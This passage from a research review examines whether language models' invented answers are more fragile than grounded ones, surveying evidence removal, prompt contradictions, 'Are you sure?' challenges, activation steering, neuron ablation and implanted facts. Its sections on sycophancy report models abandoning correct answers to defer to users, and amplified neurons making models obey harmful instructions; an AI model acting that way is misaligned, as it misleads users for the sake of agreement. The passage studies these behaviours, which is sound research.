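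Evidence can also be hard to remove completely. If two passages both give the number of patients, deleting either one leaves the other, so a well-supported sentence looks independent of both. Removing all the documents at once avoids this problem, which is one reason the simple gap detects errors better than the passage-by-passage scores. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for tracing statements to their sources, can miss indirect support. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement may depend on the first and show no direct link to the document. Conversely, an invented sentence about side effects may escape detection because removing the documents makes it less probable, even though they only introduced the topic of medicine.

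Knowledge from training is a more basic problem. If the model already knows a fact in the document, removing it may hardly affect the sentence. This is probably why the gap had an AUROC of only 0.603 on RAGBench, a set of short factual answers. The low gap is partly correct, because the sentence may be grounded in training instead, but the benchmark measures only whether the document supports it.

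## Contradicting the model in the prompt

A tester can add a false claim to the prompt instead of removing evidence, and see whether the model accepts it. If a user tells a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia, everything the model learned about Canberra is still in its weights. The redundancy intuition therefore predicts that the model will keep an answer it learned and may drop one it invented. But the false claim is also a kind of evidence. Users are sometimes right, and they usually supply a document because they want answers based on it.

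### Repeating a wrong answer

In 2024 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Ilja Kuzborskij, András György and Csaba Szepesvári turned this prediction into a score. They wanted to separate two kinds of uncertainty that make a model's answers vary and that semantic entropy mixes together. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, which may have many right answers, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

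In their method, iterative prompting, the tester puts a possible answer into the prompt and asks the question again. They can repeat a wrong answer many times and track the probability of the right one. If a model has learned that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, repeated mentions of Paris should hardly lower the probability of "London". If it has not learned when a little-known bridge opened, a few mentions of 1934 may be enough to make it answer 1934.

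For the score, the tester samples an answer y₁ to the question x, adds it to the prompt and samples y₂. This gives a joint distribution over pairs of answers, Q̃(y₁, y₂) = Q(y₁ | x) Q(y₂ | x, y₁), and longer series work the same way. The score, as Kang and colleagues present it, is the mutual information

I(Q̃) = D_KL(Q̃ ‖ Q̃⊗)

where Q̃⊗ is the distribution that would result if each answer kept its overall frequency but did not depend on the others.

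Suppose a model names two Brazilian mathematicians equally often, whichever name is already in the prompt. Each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 0.25, and the mutual information is zero. Suppose it also gives 1931 and 1934 equally often for the bridge, but repeats the year in the prompt 90% of the time. The two matching pairs then have a probability of 0.45 each and the two mixed pairs 0.05 each, so

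I = 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37 nats

The entropy of the first answer is 0.69 nats in both cases, so semantic entropy can't distinguish them.

The score is also a lower bound on how far the model is from the truth. Let P̃ be the true distribution of answers, and assume that under P̃ the answers are independent, since mentioning 1934 doesn't change when the bridge opened. The distance then splits into two parts:

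D_KL(Q̃ ‖ P̃) = I(Q̃) + D_KL(Q̃⊗ ‖ P̃)

The last term can't be negative, so the distance is at least I(Q̃). A tester who measures strong dependence between answers can conclude, without knowing the right answer, that the model's distribution is wrong.

The bound is uninformative when the score is low, because a wrong answer that never changes scores zero, as it does with semantic entropy. The independence assumption can also fail. Someone who has just heard one Brazilian mathematician's name may well offer a different one, and if a model does the same, its answer depends on the earlier name for a reason other than ignorance.

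Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reported that their score did about as well as semantic entropy on questions with one right answer, and better when the test also included questions with many right answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer programs and treats a score of zero as a sign that the program is probably correct. This inference doesn't follow from the bound, though it may often be right. Kang and colleagues describe the method but leave it out of their comparison of 16 detectors.

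### Why a known answer can change

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates a model's resistance to a false claim into two parts. The truth margin is how strongly the model favours the true answer beforehand, and manipulation sensitivity is how far a given push shifts that preference. (Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.)

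For example, suppose a model favours Canberra over Sydney by 20 to 1, a margin of ln 20, or about 3.0. It favours 1931 over 1934 by 1.5 to 1, a margin of about 0.4. A push of 1.0 changes the date but not the capital, which lets a tester tell the guess from the fact. A push of 4.0 is too strong to do this because it changes both answers, and a push of 0.2 is too weak to change either.

Only the margin has much to do with knowledge. The push depends on how much the model defers to a user who seems to object and how much it relies on text in the prompt, whoever wrote it. A changed answer can therefore result from deference, reliance on context or a lack of knowledge, and the change alone doesn't show which.

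Knowledge of related facts makes a model's answers somewhat more resistant to contradiction. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of peers who gave Qwen3 the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on facts with well-known neighbouring facts, and from 76% to 60% on facts with poorly known ones. But the two groups overlap too much to tell from a changed answer which group a fact belongs to.

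### Falsehoods planted in a text

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested how much models rely on context. It compared Pythia models, which use attention to combine information from different tokens, with Mamba models, which use a state-space design that carries a running summary of the text. The two families had the same training data, and the researchers paired models of similar size. They took 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and placed a false version of each among unrelated true sentences, in texts of 9 or 31 lines.

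With the longer texts, attention models with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood on 93.5–100% of items about facts they knew. Mamba models of similar sizes repeated it on 26–75% of items about facts that both models in a pair knew. On these shared facts, the 410-million-parameter attention model repeated the falsehood 92% of the time (80 of 87), slightly less than on all the facts it knew.

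Knowing a fact did almost nothing to stop the attention models from repeating a falsehood that contradicted it. Pythia-1B knew only 27 of the 111 facts without the text. It repeated the falsehood on 73 of the 78 items about facts that it and its partner both knew, and on about 251 of the other 255. Based on those counts, using acceptance of the falsehood to detect missing knowledge would give an AUROC of about 0.52.

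However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the text, and the question began "According to the text". "Sydney" was therefore the right answer and was grounded in the supplied text, while a Mamba model that answered "Canberra" had failed to follow the instruction. The experiment shows that knowledge from training seldom interferes when an attention model reads from a text, but not that the same model would stop answering "Canberra" if a passage mentioned Sydney in passing. The models tested were also base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and none had more than 3 billion parameters.

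In the longer texts, the Mamba models repeated false claims about book authors 35% of the time and about chemical symbols 37% of the time, compared with 67% for capitals and planets. The Pythia models also resisted most on authors, though they still repeated the false claim on 83% of items. These results fit the redundancy intuition, since a name that nearly always appears beside its book may be harder to displace.

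### "Are you sure?"

Asking a model only "Are you sure?" suggests no particular answer, so it tests deference more than reliance on context. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that such challenges changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven classification tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and then repeatedly asked whether it was sure. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after one challenge. They report rates of about 32.5% for changes from right to wrong and about 12.5% for changes from wrong to right.

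These figures are probably shares of all questions, which implies a fall of 20 points, reasonably close to the observed 25. They can't be shares of the changed answers, because the net loss would then be 20% of the changes, and a fall of 25 points would need more changes than there were questions. If they are shares of all questions, the model lost about 46% of its right answers (32.5 out of 70) and corrected about 42% of its wrong ones (12.5 out of 30). Some wrong answers presumably changed to other wrong answers, so wrong answers may have changed more often than right ones, but so many right answers changed that the test would be of little use.

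The wording of the challenge caused most of the drop in accuracy. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the original question instead of asking "Are you sure?", accuracy rose over the rounds from 69.1% to 74.2%. The share of responses that began with an apology fell from 100% to 44%. GPT-3.5 had the same knowledge in both conditions, so it lost correct answers mostly because it deferred to the challenge.

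Later models also differ in how they respond to particular wordings. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and challenged each first answer in two ways, separately. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected after "You are wrong!" |
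|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Gemini 3 Pro responded much as the fragility hypothesis predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood the doubtful question but gave up most of its right answers when told it was wrong, while GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to the question. A tester who used only one of the challenges would reach the wrong conclusion about one of these models. (Newer Gemini, Claude and GPT models have since replaced these.)

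The counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so they don't measure how fragile the wrong answers were overall. The questions also need reasoning, so a second attempt can correct a slip without any change in what the model knows.

In SycEval, a 2025 study of mathematics and medical questions, models made sycophantic changes in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right, according to *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025). The effect also varied by subject in *Who Flips?* (2026), where plausible arguments for a wrong answer changed more answers on law and moral disputes than on mathematics.

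### Whether the model still has the answer

If a model gives up a right answer under challenge because it lacks the knowledge, that answer should not return when the challenge is removed. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this with eight small models. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, then argued for a specific wrong answer over up to four turns, ending with an appeal to authority. Depending on the model, it abandoned 52–96% of its right answers.

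The researchers then asked the questions again in a fresh conversation, and the eight models gave 921 of the 1,010 abandoned answers (91%) again. When the researchers asked again within the original conversation, the results varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 8% of cases and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in all of them, although both had abandoned their answers on more than 90% of questions.

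The two follow-up questions were worded differently, which could explain part of the gap. In a stricter comparison, Dutta and colleagues used the same final question for 46 of Llama's abandoned answers. Llama got 16 right with the full conversation in the prompt, and 42 right when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the argument. They found no clear difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested this way.

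The way the conversation presents the false claim also affects how often models give the false answer. They gave it in 70 of 167 cases when the prompt still contained the user's assertions and the model's own acceptance of them, and in 13 when the prompt presented the same claims as unverified quotations.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) finds a similar dependence on context in five model-dataset combinations where the effect of pressure was strongest. The study measures how far a model's answers remain from those it gave before any pressure. Removing the strongest challenge reduced this gap from 0.462 to 0.408, and removing the medium one as well reduced it to 0.278. Every version ended with an instruction to disregard the challenges, but the gap fell almost to zero only when all of them were removed.

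Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues copied activations between runs and traced sycophantic answers to late layers that overrode an already correct representation.

A model that changes its answer in response to an argument has therefore usually retained the information behind its original answer. But an answer that returns in a fresh conversation isn't necessarily grounded, because a model can also repeat the same error consistently. Dutta and colleagues also challenged only correct answers, so their results can't show whether models abandon invented answers more easily.

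### Invented experts

A tester can also attach a falsehood to a subject that the model knows well. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) describes a five-turn test that does this. A language model interviewer asks about a concept such as natural selection, then requests an example and a checkable detail. In the fourth turn, it mentions an invented expert, such as a Professor Eleanor Vance, and asks the model to evaluate her view. The fifth turn tests whether the model adds inventions of its own.

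An advantage of the design is that the expert doesn't exist, so any specific account of her work must be a confabulation. Baxi tested nine models on eight concepts, giving them anything from a full reference text to none. In 18% of conversations, a panel of three language models scored the accuracy of the response to the invented expert below 0.5 out of 1. No human checked the panel's scores. Baxi also acknowledges that a model may discuss the expert because the user asked it to, rather than because it failed to notice that she doesn't exist.

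Baxi's overall ranking of the models is much less useful. It uses the index

CI = (HOC × CRI) / (FAR′ + 1 − SAS′)

HOC is the largest cut to the reference text at which accuracy stays at 0.7 or above, and CRI is the average relevance and coherence of the responses. FAR′ is accuracy on responses with low relevance and coherence, and SAS′ is relevance and coherence on responses with at least some accuracy. Because FAR′ is in the denominator, greater accuracy on low-relevance, low-coherence responses lowers the score. GPT-5 scored 0.690 / (0.982 + 0.310) = 0.534. If its FAR′ had been 0.5 instead of 0.982 and nothing else had changed, it would have scored 0.85.

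This explains why accuracy on the invented expert correlated negatively with the index (−0.817). Baxi concludes that rejecting fabrications strongly predicts robustness, but models with more accurate responses tended to rank lower. The labels are also unreliable. Baxi defines "brittle" as a score of 0.30 or less, yet applies it to GPT-5 and to three other models that scored between 0.46 and 0.55. The ranking therefore doesn't reliably show which models resist fabrication.

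### Training a model to defer or to hold firm

Assistants learn partly from people's preferences between responses. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes favoured an agreeable wrong answer over a correct one. Training on such preferences can increase the push from a user's objection without changing the model's knowledge. If the push rises to 4.0, it exceeds Canberra's margin of 3.0, and the model changes that answer as well as the year it guessed.

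Training a model to hold firm can reduce the push to 0.2. The model then keeps Canberra, but it also keeps 1931 for a bridge that opened in 1952. Learned misconceptions and self-consistent errors would be harder still to dislodge, because their margins already favour the wrong answer by a long way. (Researchers also challenge models that they have trained on false facts, to see how firmly the training took hold.)

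A model that resists all correction can't learn from a user who is right. Whenever a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked it the question twice in fresh conversations and accepted an answer only if both attempts agreed on it. This removed the last 2 persistent false answers in a set of 200 cases. On a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, the number of right answers fell from 163 to zero, because the fresh conversations left out the user's evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can also make models worse at accepting valid corrections.

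Larger models often resist better. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 gave way on 90% of known answers, the 4-billion version on 83% and the 9-billion version on 55%. Across 56 models, De Marez and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models had a greater truth margin and were less sensitive to manipulation, while larger base models had a greater margin but were slightly more sensitive. A larger assistant's greater resistance therefore partly reflects knowledge and partly reflects a change in how it responds to pressure.

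A tester can avoid some of these problems by adding text that is on topic but neutral about the answer. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares models' answers with and without such text. Across 26 models and six benchmarks, stable answers were more often correct. Neutral text gives the model no objection to defer to and no false claim to copy, so a change in the answer is better evidence that the original was weakly supported than a change after a contradiction.

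## Ablating and steering internal components

A contradiction in the prompt tests a model's knowledge and its deference at the same time. Researchers can instead perturb the model directly by steering its activations or ablating some of its neurons or attention heads. Unlike random noise, these interventions have a target, so the results depend on how well the researcher chose it.

### Steering errors made with and without knowledge

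*HACK* comes closest to directly testing why a model gives a wrong answer. It asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each trivia question six times. It counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference and as unknown if none did. It then put the known questions into new prompts and collected the errors. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also told it to be truthful. Such errors occurred on about 4–6% of the known questions in TriviaQA.

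To steer a model, the researchers averaged its activations over correct answers (F) and over errors (H), then added a multiple of the difference to the activations E for a new question:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

They changed only the 48 attention heads whose activations best distinguished errors from correct answers. They drew 1,000 examples of each kind and, in each of three random splits, used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Each kind of error had its own steering direction. The table gives the share of TriviaQA errors that steering corrected, as a range across four prompt styles.

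| Model | Errors on unknown facts | Errors on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.7–6.6% | 18.1–21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–16.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2–7.4% | 13.6–18.5% |

Steering pushes the model the same way for every question, so the push can't contain a specific answer, such as the name of Greenland's national animal. If steering corrects an answer, the correct answer must have come from the model's weights or from a lucky guess. A corrected answer is therefore decent evidence that the model had the knowledge, and the gap between the columns supports this.

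A successful correction is weaker evidence that the model knew the fact, because errors on unknown facts are far more common. Gemma failed all six attempts on 6,991 TriviaQA questions, and with the truthful prompts it made errors on about 640 questions whose answers it knew. At the correction rates for those prompts, steering would correct about 420 of the 6,991 errors and 125 of the 640. Some of the 420 would be lucky guesses, and others would be facts that the model knew but had failed to produce in six attempts. A failed correction is even weaker evidence that the model didn't know the fact, since steering left about four in five errors on known facts uncorrected.

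These results don't show that confabulations are fragile. The errors on unknown facts are the closest to confabulation, and steering corrected fewer of them. But the table includes only changes from wrong to right. If steering changes an invented date from 1931 to 1934, the answer is fragile but still counts as a failed correction. Errors on known facts were also more likely to be corrected, because the researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly in another prompt. A random perturbation of the same size might correct some of these errors too, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

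*HACK* also found that models made 9–43% of their errors on known facts with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. These errors recurred across different prompts more often than other errors on known facts, so a wrong answer can persist even when the model knows the right one.

### Steering that corrected nothing

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and corrected no errors. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a TriviaQA question correctly. They then took the difference between the average activations for errors and for correct answers, and added it at one layer, just before the first word of the answer. They tried six strengths on each model, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other.

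Several differences from *HACK* could have lowered the rate:

- Roy and colleagues steered all errors together, and most of them were probably on facts the models didn't know. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly.
- They changed one layer at one position, while *HACK* changed 48 selected heads.
- Their probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so the direction may have had little to do with errors.
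- They chose the layer where the probe worked best, which may be a poor place to steer. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), two layers of a Qwen model detected empathy equally well, but steering succeeded 75% of the time at one and 58% at the other.

The mixture of errors alone can't explain the result. The two largest models together made about 460 errors. Steering would have corrected about 20 of them even at 4.7%, *HACK*'s lowest rate for unknown facts.

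A rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues repeated the experiment with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and again report no corrections. Sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones, so either the steering garbled the answers at every strength or there was an error in the steering or scoring. They don't report how many answers changed at all or how many correct answers survived, either of which would help settle this. For Pythia-6.9B, the paper also reports that the probe trails a simple confidence score by 0.157 in the text but by 0.101 in a table. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that errors resist steering, and *HACK*'s small but positive rates are more credible.

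The choice of strengths also matters. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A judge model classed each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered (no longer answering the prompt coherently). As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The best strength varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. In two of the models, one method of building the steering direction needed about 20 times as much strength as another. Averaged over all strengths, success rates were only 11–23%.

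Those concepts involved style and topic, such as using emojis or mentioning machine learning, so the rates don't carry over to facts, but the problem of choosing a steering strength probably does. If steering at a fixed strength changes one answer but not another, the second may be better grounded, or it may only have needed stronger steering. Fan and colleagues predicted the outcome fairly well from activations at the first few tokens (a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on new concepts), so a tester could at least identify some cases where the steering was too weak or too strong.

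### A readable direction need not be a cause

Roy and colleagues suggest that their probes may have found something that accompanies errors without causing them. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the invented things from the real ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But when they steered along the difference between the average activations for invented and real things, the model refused less often and fabricated more.

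They built two further directions from the model's output weights, one that makes cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" more likely and one that makes refusals more likely. The cautious direction also separated real from invented things almost perfectly, and steering along it reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%. Yet it was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of only 0.12. On a harder set of questions, steering worked better when the cautious direction was rotated 15 degrees towards refusal. The model then refused 60% of questions about plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora, and wrongly refused roughly one of the 55 questions about real things.

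The small cosine can't by itself explain why steering fails. Galeone and colleagues found similarly small values for behaviours they could steer easily, because many different directions can separate the same two groups. The important evidence is the effect of moving the activations. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, recommends comparing this effect with that of random directions of the same size, which shows how much of it comes from disturbance alone.

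### A direction for confabulation

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) studied confabulation in the strict sense. They wrote questions about real and invented entities in eight categories, including proteins, airports and legal topics. Llama 3 8B listed headaches and facial pain when asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist.

They recorded activations at layer 14 just before the answer began, and used sparse principal component analysis to find a direction separating the two groups. A classifier trained on the celebrity questions was 91.5–99% accurate on the other categories, but one trained on the medical questions was close to chance on most of them. A classifier trained on questions that needed no knowledge of the entity, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, was also close to chance. The direction therefore seems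 to reflect how the model responds to a factual question about an unfamiliar name, not just the name's unfamiliarity.

Ardoin and colleagues then used the direction from the celebrity questions to steer answers in every category. Moderate steering away from confabulation reduced made-up details about unknown entities and hardly changed answers about known ones. When asked again about the disorder, the model answered that no such condition existed. Only very strong steering made it lose facts about real entities. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that factual answers are more robust to steering than confabulations.

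Among the steering experiments, this is the best support for the fragility hypothesis, since steering in the same direction at the same strength removed confabulations before facts. But Ardoin and colleagues built that direction from the difference between known and unknown entities, so it was likely to affect facts and confabulations differently. The model also already admitted ignorance about some invented entities, so refusing was an easy alternative to confabulating, while it had no similar tendency to deny knowing about Dubai's airport. A random direction might not produce the same asymmetry.

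The outcome also differs from the one in *HACK*. When steering changes an invented list of symptoms into an admission of ignorance, there is no right answer to replace the wrong one. A confabulation can therefore be easy to remove even when it is impossible to correct, and a study that counts only corrections will miss its fragility.

### Damage from strong steering

Steering along even a well-chosen direction can reduce errors by making the model worse in general. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. The strongest setting worked largely by making the model answer "no" more often. The hallucination rate fell to 6.0% on the validation set, but on the test set the share of real objects that the model recognised fell from 92% to 73%.

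Huang's review gives a similar example from text. An earlier method that steers selected attention heads, much as *HACK* does, raised the share of LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. It also raised the model's average loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41, so the model gave each correct next token about 22% less probability on average. A test that ignores this damage will count an answer as fragile when the model has become worse at answering questions in general.

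### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons associated with errors. They measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to the answer tokens in correct and incorrect TriviaQA answers, then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. They kept the neurons with positive weights, which made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of six models.

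The few neurons that remained predicted errors on TriviaQA with 70–84% accuracy, against 56–68% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, where any confident answer is a confabulation, the classifiers were 72–97% accurate in five models but only 43% accurate in Llama 3.1 8B, below the 51% for random neurons.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user objected and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call these behaviors over-compliance. The neurons thus seem to affect whether a model goes along with a request, not whether it has a basis for a particular answer. Amplifying them can therefore make a model more likely to abandon even an answer it knows.

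Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the finding in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection held up, with AUROCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions for Gemma. The effect of intervention was much smaller. Switching the neurons off changed accuracy as follows:

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
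|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a real but modest causal effect. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 points, both statistically significant drops, but it should have raised accuracy if the neurons caused wrong answers. Doubling them also lowered accuracy. On TriviaQA, intervening on random neurons from the same layers accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points. Cavus and colleagues also count refusals as wrong, so a less compliant model that declined more questions would appear less accurate. The results fit a small general disturbance at least as well as a mechanism for hallucination.

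### Redundant components

Cavus and colleagues also found that the selected neurons have many possible substitutes. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. A penalty that pushes weights to zero tends to keep one of a group of correlated neurons and drop the rest, more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the sets overlapped only moderately.

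Suppose a model uses two attention heads to answer a question about Australia's capital, and each can retrieve "Canberra" without the other. If we ablate one, the answer stays the same, but this doesn't show that the ablated head was unused. We would have to ablate both to see that the model depends on them. Galeone and colleagues may have met this problem when they ablated the 500 neurons in one layer that best distinguished real from invented things. The model's behaviour didn't change. This could be because the layer carried the same information in other ways, or because those neurons never influenced the answer.

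*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) removed the 50 most influential attention heads from a detector's inputs, and the detector kept its AUROC on TriviaQA. The model itself was unchanged, so this shows only that many heads contain the same information about errors.

The fragility hypothesis also relies on redundancy, so an answer may survive an ablation because it is well supported or because the ablation missed the components that mattered. Researchers can separate these explanations only by ablating more and more components and comparing how quickly different answers fail, but damage to the rest of the model becomes a problem as the ablations grow.

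### Ablating heads that follow a false premise

Ablation gives clearer results when two sources of evidence conflict and the researcher knows which one the answer should depend on. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions that assumed something false about an image, such as the presence of an object that wasn't there. They paired each misleading question with a neutral one about the same image.

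They measured a model's preference for the false answer as

L = ln p(false answer) − ln p(true answer)

They then copied the activation of one attention head from the run with the neutral question into the run with the misleading one, and scored the head by how far L fell. Suppose the false answer starts at 60% and the true one at 30%, so L is ln 2, or about 0.69. If copying one head's activation makes both 40%, L falls to zero and the head scores 0.69. A positive score means the head was pushing the model towards the false premise, and a negative score means it was pushing the model away from it.

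Jiang and colleagues chose the heads using 256 examples and tested them on 500 others. In all five models, switching off the driving heads reduced hallucinations, and switching off the resisting heads increased them. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, switching off the driving heads reduced the hallucination rate from 44.4% to 22.4%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, averaged over five random choices, left the rate close to normal, so the reduction depended on which heads were switched off. Switching off driving heads selected on questions about objects also reduced errors on questions about attributes and relations.

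In this experiment, the false answer was based on the wording of the question, which was the wrong basis. Switching off the driving heads weakened the wording's influence on the answer. This is like removing evidence, but inside the model, and the answers that changed were the ones that depended on the question's wording.

The ablation experiments measured only hallucinations, so they don't show how many correct answers stayed correct. A second method gives a partial indication. It uses the resisting heads to detect conflicts and switches off the driving heads only when it finds one.

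| Model | Hallucination rate, before → after | Accuracy on neutral questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 24.1% | 78.2% → 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 26.4% | 74.7% → 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 26.2% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 46.8% | 73.5% → 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 67.6% | 63.4% → 56.9% |

On neutral questions, the heads are switched off only when the detector gives a false alarm, so ablating them all the time would probably lose more correct answers.

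### The missing comparison

No study appears to have applied the same ablation to correct and confabulated answers and compared how many of each survive. The experiments above either target components selected for their connection with errors or report results for only one kind of answer.

The nearest substitute is to copy activations between runs. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran each of 61 prompts 20 times on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found 27 that produced at least two correct and two hallucinated responses. For eight of these, Akarlar copied an activation from a hallucinated response into a correct one, then did the reverse. At the best layer for each direction, hallucinated activations corrupted 87.5% of correct responses, and correct activations fixed 33.3% of hallucinated ones. Averaged over layers, the figures were 68.5% and 16.0%.

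This appears to contradict the fragility hypothesis, because the correct responses were much easier to overturn. But the test excluded facts that the model always answered correctly and inventions that it always repeated, so the correct responses may have had little support. When Akarlar simply asked the eight prompts again, only 10.4% of responses were correct. Disrupting a rare correct response may return the model to its usual answer. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with that 10.4%, but a fairer baseline would be how often correct responses turn into hallucinations after an unrelated change. The controls don't measure this, because they cover only corrections.

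The numbers are also unstable, with 24 trials for each main condition. Akarlar reports the correction rate for a change at layer 20 and the first step as 33.3% in one comparison, 29.2% in another and 12.5% in a third. The claim that corrections need changes over several steps is based on a rise from 12.5% to 33.3%, but a change at a single step had already reached 33.3% in another comparison.

A better test would start with correct answers and confabulations to which the model gives equal probability. Otherwise, the confabulations might fail first only because the model was less sure of them. The researcher would ablate the same randomly chosen heads for both groups, increase the number gradually, and count any change of answer, with garbled output counted separately. (Knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact in the weights, could supply facts whose origin the researcher controls.)

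The researcher would also have to decide what replaces an ablated activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three options in Qwen2.5-32B: setting activations to zero, replacing them with an average, and using counterfactual values that push the model towards a wrong answer. Counterfactual values reduced accuracy most, because they add misleading information as well as removing the original information. A model that stops answering correctly under counterfactual values might therefore still have answered correctly if the original information had only been removed.

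## Testing facts that researchers implanted

When a model gives the year a little-known bridge was built, nobody can tell from its weights whether it learned the year or guessed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a false claim and then testing the model on it, because they know which text the model learned the claim from, how often the text repeated it, and that it is false. If the false claim resists challenges as well as the model's genuine knowledge does, its resistance can't come from being true.

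An implanted fact, like a popular misconception, has a basis in training, so it is not a confabulation. The fragility hypothesis therefore predicts that a thoroughly taught falsehood will survive content-preserving perturbations, while one implanted by a superficial edit will not.

### Edits that came undone in conversation

Some editing methods change a few of the model's weights directly. ROME calculates a small change to one layer that makes the model connect a subject with a new object, such as the novel *Misery* with Richard Dawkins as its author. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers.

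In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied 50 successful MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4 played a user who chatted about related subjects without mentioning the new answer. In 38% of the conversations the model went back to the original answer, and in another 22% it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. In one conversation, the model recalled that Dawkins was a biologist and then contradicted itself about who wrote *Misery*. The reversions suggest that the original fact was still in the weights and that related topics gave the model other ways to reach it.

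They also measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave the new answer to different kinds of questions. IKE, the third method in the table, puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

| Question | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Equivalent wording | 74.7% | 78.2% | 98.0% |
| Fill in the blank, after a related passage | 24.7% | 43.9% | 98.3% |
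| User doubts the answer | 16.9% | 24.2% | 1.3% |

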